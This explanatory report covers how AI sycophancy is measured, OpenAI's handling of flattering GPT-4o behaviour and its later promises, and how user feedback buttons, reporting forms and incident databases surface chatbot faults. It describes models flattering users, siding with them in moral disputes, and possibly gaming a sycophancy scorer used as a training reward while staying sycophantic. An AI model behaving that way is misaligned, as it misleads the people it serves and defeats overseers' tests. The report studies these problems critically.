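Researchers still disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), which examines 13 versions of language models from before and after post-training, attributes some of the disagreement to how sycophancy is usually measured. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. That count depends on both the effect of the objection and the model's initial confidence in its answer. If an objection cuts the odds of the right answer to a third of their previous value, a model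 that was 60 per cent sure falls to 33 per cent and changes its answer, while a model that was 90 per cent sure falls to 75 per cent and keeps it. Both models gave the user's opinion the same weight, but the count would label only one sycophantic. According to the paper, post-training changes a model's initial confidence far more than it changes the effect of the user's opinion.

This criticism applies to tests with a right answer, and much less to advice about quarrels. Uncertainty about a fact cannot explain the results the same paper cites from the ELEPHANT benchmark, in which models endorsed the user's side in 48 per cent of moral conflicts, whichever side the user took.

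### Complaints as an alarm

User feedback contributed to the sycophancy in the April update, but it also helped expose the problem. People posted their conversations online, journalists reported on them, and OpenAI was monitoring user feedback along with its internal signals when it decided to act. The public noticed the problem before OpenAI's planned checks caught it.

Posted conversations revealed the sycophancy better than ratings did, partly because the judges were no longer just the users the chatbot had praised. A screenshot reaches thousands of people who have no stake in the business plan and can see at once that the praise is absurd. It also shows them what the chatbot wrote. A thumbs-up records only that somebody liked the response, and few users leave one.

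Users raised the alarm quickly because the fault was easy to see and affected many people. They might not have done so for the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced, where the chatbot treated 98 per cent of users properly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a fault affecting only 2 per cent of them would still have reached 10 million people. Those people would have been the least likely to complain, because they were getting the answers they wanted.

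On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users complained again, this time about losing the model that OpenAI had just finished repairing. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-5 was a clear improvement. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the new default model gave 44 per cent fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o, and scored 0.052 on OpenAI's sycophancy test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early trials, sycophantic answers fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

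Many users protested anyway. Some missed GPT-4o's warmth and described it as a lost friend, while others had built their work around it and resented losing it without notice. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

The August protesters wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April, so it would be unfair to dismiss their protest as a demand for flattery. It was also reasonable to complain about a sudden change to a tool. But the protest was not evidence that GPT-4o gave better answers. Anyone could check the April complaints by reading the conversations, while the August complaints were mostly about what people valued, and users know things about this that a company's tests do not measure.

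OpenAI's compromise left the less sycophantic model as the default and gave some people a choice. Keeping the warmth and removing only the undue agreement would be simpler, but the two may be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Readers seem to respond mainly to the agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared warm replies with machine-like ones and found that the style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

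### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI made several promises in its two accounts, some of which have left a public record.

| Promise of April and May 2025 | What OpenAI has published since |
|---|---|
| Include sycophancy tests in the checks before a launch | Sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025; no section on sycophancy in the August 2026 report on ChatGPT's new default models |
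| Extend its tests to problems beyond sycophancy | A test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT from October 2025, with results again in August 2026 |
| Treat faults in behaviour as a reason to block a launch | Blocking tests for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, before wider use inside the company as a coding agent |
| Explain the known limitations of smaller updates | A full safety report on the August 2026 update, including results that had got worse |

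The GPT-5 result is the best evidence that OpenAI acted on sycophancy itself, but it is weaker because OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward during training. A model can learn to satisfy a particular scorer while remaining sycophantic, much as GPT-4o learned to satisfy people who pressed thumbs-up. The trials with real users are somewhat reassuring, though OpenAI called them preliminary and gave only the percentage fall, so readers cannot tell how common sycophantic answers were before or after.

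In May 2025, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch checks, and that October it announced a new set of test conversations on the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on the August 2026 update, includes results for adults and teenagers. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can praise a user's bad business plan without making the user dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy before each launch, but without published scores, nobody outside the company can compare the current default model with GPT-5 on sycophancy.

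The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because the public usually doesn't learn about launches that OpenAI prevents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes blocking tests that followed a security incident and concern about the model's hacking ability. These tests show that OpenAI can make a behaviour test binding, but not that it would hold back a popular chatbot for flattering people. Another promise, to let volunteers try new models early, applied only "in some cases", which made it hard to break.

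Two of the remedies in the first account might make sycophancy worse. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If it measures satisfaction by whether people come back, it may reward sycophancy, because Cheng's participants were more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI also promised more personalisation. Letting people choose a blunt or friendly manner is probably harmless, but the Meta study gives reason for caution about giving a model its user's profile.

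OpenAI still learns from users' preferences. GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI trains it on how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness. OpenAI now also uses complaints in testing. For the August 2026 update, it collected conversations in which users had reported a factual error and ran the new models on them. A separate grader with web access checked the facts, so users' approval did not decide the score. The larger new model's rate of factual errors was roughly 60 per cent lower than the previous default's.

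The same update produced another conflict between OpenAI's tests. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent with the previous default to 90.1 per cent with the larger new model. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. Unlike in April 2025, the trials had looked for bad replies instead of relying on users' approval, and OpenAI published the worse result on the day of the launch and promised to investigate why the results differed.

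## Feedback buttons as a way to find faults

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT can also alert a company to wrong answers. But few people press them, and users cannot report mistakes they do not notice. Even a valid complaint does little good unless someone at the company investigates it and can fix the fault.

### A survey of 32 feedback tools

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies collect complaints about AI. The researchers, based in Berkeley, California, and at eBay, inspected 40 products that use generative AI, most of them popular, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. In March 2025, eight of the 40, including Yelp's assistant and Walmart's customer service, had no feedback tool for their AI.

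The researchers compared the other 32 on 16 points, such as where the button was and which problems users could choose from. Almost all the products invited complaints, but fewer invited praise. Many companies had only slightly adapted a general satisfaction survey or bug report, so users had no obvious way to report a biased or offensive answer. Some products had a feedback tool on their website but not in their phone app.

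Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, lawyers and privacy specialists, each assessed three products against 11 criteria. They found it hard to tell apart feedback options such as "irrelevant" and "inaccurate". Other forms used jargon such as "overactive refusal". Most products gave no indication of who would see the feedback, how the company would use it or what other data would go with it. Some explained this, but only on a form that opened after the product had sent the user's vote.

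Finally, the researchers built a clickable prototype and tested it with 13 eBay buyers and sellers aged 36 to 70. Each participant imagined a problem with one of eBay's AI features, such as an inaccurate or offensive response, and showed on a video call how they would report it.

### What people think a thumbs-down is for

Participants readily used the thumbs buttons when an answer was unhelpful or irrelevant. When the problem seemed harmful or technical, some didn't use them because they saw them as a way to vote. Instead, they searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself, expecting a longer exchange. This makes sense, because someone who thinks an answer could hurt people wants somebody to act on it, and a vote only expresses an opinion.

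Legal problems, which are among the most serious complaints, were even harder to report. Participants doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law, and legal reports in the existing products usually took more steps and involved far more text. Frik and colleagues suggest an option called "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", so that users do not have to be sure that a law was broken.

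Their recommended design has five main parts:

- Clearly visible thumbs go directly below the answer, with a label such as "Share feedback".
- An optional form lists six to eight common problems and "Other", with a box for comments. A thumb on its own still counts.
- A separate "Report a problem" link in a menu is there for people who think a thumbs-down is not serious enough.
- A short note beside the "Submit" button links to details of who will see the feedback and what data the company will collect with it.
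- A thank-you message confirms that the feedback has arrived and, if possible, links to customer support.

The guidelines advise companies not to promise a personal reply. That is realistic for a company with millions of users, but it leaves people unsure whether anyone read their complaint. Some participants had this doubt at the start, but after trying the prototype they were more confident that eBay would act, because the tool seemed designed specifically for AI. The prototype was a mock-up with no record of repairs, so their confidence came from its appearance.

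eBay funded the research and employed two of the four authors, although the other two ran the user tests. The bigger limitation is that participants had a problem described to them and then looked for somewhere to report it. The tests can show whether people find the button, but not whether they would notice a mistake in the first place.

### How rarely people rate answers

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often Google's programmers rated a coding assistant they use. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, the 372 regular users in the sample had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and sent it about 36,000 messages. They rated only about 200 of its replies (0.6 per cent), in about 120 conversations (2 per cent). The researchers attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work to rate a tool.

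Ratings of public chatbots also seem to be rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of users give them. This figure is not directly comparable with Google's, which is a share of replies, because someone who rates one answer a year could count as a user who gives feedback.

### Sixty reports from 50,000 wrong answers

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, of which 50,000 are wrong. Users notice 20 per cent of the errors, or 10,000, and 0.6 per cent of those who notice press the button. The company gets 60 reports, about one for every 830 wrong answers. (The 0.6 per cent is Google's rate for all replies. People who have noticed an error may well be more likely to press the button.)

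Sixty reports could still be useful if they were a random sample of the errors, but they are not. People easily spot a reply in the wrong language, while an invented date looks like any other date. The same 60 reports might break down like this:

| Kind of error | Wrong answers | Share noticed | Errors noticed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a reply in the wrong language | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 | 48 |
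| Plausible, such as an invented date | 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 12 |
| All | 50,000 | 20% | 10,000 | 60 |

Obvious errors account for a fifth of the wrong answers but four-fifths of the reports. If the company fixes all these errors, reports fall by 80 per cent, from 60 to 12, while wrong answers fall by only 20 per cent. A manager who judged the chatbot by the number of reports would greatly overestimate the improvement.

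A better button would not correct this. If ten times as many people pressed it, the company would get 600 reports, but four would still be about obvious errors for every one about a plausible error. To change the proportions, the company would have to help users notice plausible errors, for instance by showing a source's date beside the claim.

Some errors harm people who never see the feedback button. If a neighbour had asked ChatGPT about Arve Hjalmar Holmen and believed its false story that he had committed murder, neither the neighbour nor Holmen would have reported it.

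People also press thumbs-down on correct answers that they dislike or do not understand. If one in a thousand of the 950,000 correct answers got a thumbs-down, the company would receive 950 of these ratings along with the 60 genuine error reports. Only about 6 per cent of thumbs-down ratings would point to an error, and somebody would have to check the facts to find out which.

The company could instead check 1,000 answers chosen at random. It would expect to find about 50 errors, 40 of them plausible, compared with 12 plausible errors among the users' reports. Random checks do not depend on what users notice, but they are poor at finding rare faults. A dangerous answer that appears once in 100,000 replies has about a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, but a user who notices it could report it that day.

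### Inferring satisfaction from the next message

Ratings are explicit feedback, but a company can also infer implicit feedback from behaviour. Nam and colleagues looked for it in people's follow-up messages. For example, "Thanks, that fixed the build error" suggests that the previous reply worked, while "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" suggests that it did not. The researchers had a language model classify each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model often classified pasted error messages as negative, so a second step separated them from the programmer's own words.

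About 8 per cent of messages had a positive or negative tone (7 per cent were negative), more than 13 times the share of replies with a rating. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model's label matched theirs in 75 per cent of cases overall and 85 per cent of negative ones. This is accurate enough to pick out conversations for a person to read, but not to judge an individual answer.

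The method also shares the button's main weakness, since it measures what the user thought of the reply. The researchers acknowledge that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. People who leave after one answer give no signal, and about a third of the conversations contained only one user message. A visitor who asks a library's chatbot for its closing time would probably leave after one answer, and would discover a mistake only after the chat had ended.

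When users do object, their comments can help a model fix faults that it does not find by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the researchers planted errors in good answers. In one example, they changed a command to delete inactive accounts into a command to delete every account. Two models then revised the answers with and without simulated user feedback. The feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 per cent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 per cent for the smaller one. Feedback from real conversations also led to more repairs, although the automated check on those repairs agreed only weakly with human judgement.

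However, much real feedback concerns one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real feedback and found that only 47.9 per cent should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not reporting a fault. A company that treated every such comment as a correction would make its chatbot worse for other people.

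Implicit feedback raises a privacy problem that a button mostly avoids. People choose to press a button, but they type a follow-up message to get help, and may not expect the company to analyse its tone. The Google study used records of employees at work, but the same analysis of a public chatbot would cover messages about illness, debt or a failing marriage. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* goes further and investigates mouse movements and eye tracking as signals of what users like. A company could reduce the intrusion by telling users about the analysis, letting them refuse it and keeping only the results it needs.

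Feedback buttons can also send more than people expect. One of Frik's participants was displeased that the feedback would include a record of the session, though most thought the record would help eBay solve the problem. A complaint is often useless without the conversation, so a company needs to be clear about how much of the chat the button will send.

### Why useful feedback is hard to give

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what happens when a chatbot gets something wrong. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work and five did not. Several in the second group had not realised that they could give a chatbot feedback. From the interviews, the researchers identified four barriers:

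| Barrier | On the chatbot's side | On the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Its replies drift away from the original task | Gives up or starts a new chat |
| Verifiability | It gives invented or unsupported information | Skips the checking |
| Communication | It apologises but does not ask what the user meant | Cannot put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | It leaves out parts of the task or makes changes nobody asked for | Writes only "try again" |

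Verifiability matters most for finding wrong answers. One participant described reviewing the chatbot's work as "more of a gut check" than a line-by-line reading. Someone who reviews this way will notice that a report is missing a chapter but may miss a false figure.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface designed to lower these barriers. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, and open a panel in which the model prompts them for the changes they want. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

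| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length of a feedback message | 242 characters | 585 characters |
| Users' rating of the finished text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The feedback became longer and more specific, but participants were hardly any more satisfied with the final text. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. The tasks also suited FeedbackGPT, because people wrote about their own experiences and knew what the text should contain. A person asking about an unfamiliar illness could highlight any sentence but might not know which one was false.

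This feedback went to the chatbot to improve the user's own document. The company would learn about a wider fault only if it collected the comments and looked for patterns in them.

### From a complaint to a repair

Feedback works as oversight only if someone receives it, investigates, has the power to change the system and reports back. A small library could do all four. If a visitor flags a wrong closing time, a librarian could read the report, find that the chatbot used last spring's timetable, delete the old page and write to the visitor. Singapore's voluntary information card should explain how users can report a problem, which covers the first step.

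If the chatbot had the right page and still gave the wrong time, the librarian might not be able to fix the fault. The report would then have to reach the provider, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it.

A large provider can make changes, but people who complain may hear nothing. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used the account of a supposed 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers, for example about self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks but did not say which one, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and OpenAI may have investigated the other reports without replying, but the sender had no way to know.

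OpenAI does use some complaints. For example, it tested its August 2026 update on factual errors that users had reported. The published results showed that the new models made fewer errors overall, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the errors a particular user reported.

### Reporting faults to outsiders

A company that receives complaints about its own product has a reason to keep them private. In software security, independent organisations have long offered an alternative by passing reports of a weakness to every company affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for a similar system for AI, along with legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

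In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), many of the same researchers later examined 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases, and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could have the same flaw. Many AI researchers did not know the systems existed, so ordinary users are unlikely to find them.

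Their own system, FLARE-AI, creates a single report that the user can send to several developers, security agencies and databases. The main routes differ in how much work they involve and who learns of the problem:

| Route | Effort | Who learns of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One click | The company |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 6 to 9 required fields | OpenAI |
| AI Incident Database | 7 required fields | The public, if the database publishes the report |
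| FLARE-AI | 6 required fields, up to 30 in all | Recipients the user chooses |

The longer forms exist because investigators need details. The sample form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has spaces for the model's name and version, how people were using it, any known safeguards and the suspected causes. A thumbs-down supplies none of this unless the company automatically attaches the conversation and the model version. Users would soon stop reporting invented dates if they had to fill in the whole form for each one.

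Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. A central system also creates a risk that attackers could use reports of unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports itself.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). By March 2026 it contained 5,499 reports about 1,366 separate incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Chatbots presumably give far more wrong answers than that in a day, but most of those answers do no serious harm and would not belong in the database.

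The databases also have gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources are biased towards sudden, alarming events that reach the news or the courts. Slow harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produces an event that anyone can report. All the cases came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none contained a child's own account. Databases and feedback buttons therefore both miss harm that people do not recognise while it is happening.

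### Legal duties and published figures

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by actively and systematically collecting data and analysing it throughout the system's lifetime. That data could include user feedback, but a provider cannot simply wait for complaints. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Neither duty covers an ordinary library chatbot, and the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a chatbot giving the wrong closing time would not count as one.

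The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, also gives people a way to report illegal content, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page links to a form for this. A false accusation of murder might count as illegal content, but most wrong answers are legal. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce wider risks, including those to children and to users' mental well-being. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

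Companies publish more about some kinds of report than others. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page states that in the first half of 2026 the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and sent 126,597 reports to a US child protection centre. OpenAI also publishes reports under the Digital Services Act on users' notices and complaints and the action it took. These publications cover legal requests, child safety and content moderation, so they show little about how OpenAI handles a report that ChatGPT got a date wrong.

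Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed what 13 providers had published about the effects of their models (AIhub, *report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). It rated progress between 2025 and 2026 on sharing user feedback as moderate. On reporting incidents and policy violations, it rated progress as moderate for the leading companies and limited for the rest. These ratings measure improvement, so a company could make moderate progress and still publish very little.

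A provider could publish a short table every three months showing how many errors users reported, how many it confirmed, how many it fixed and how long the fixes took. The table would also need the error rate from a random check of answers, so that readers could tell whether complaints fell because the chatbot made fewer mistakes or because users missed more of them.
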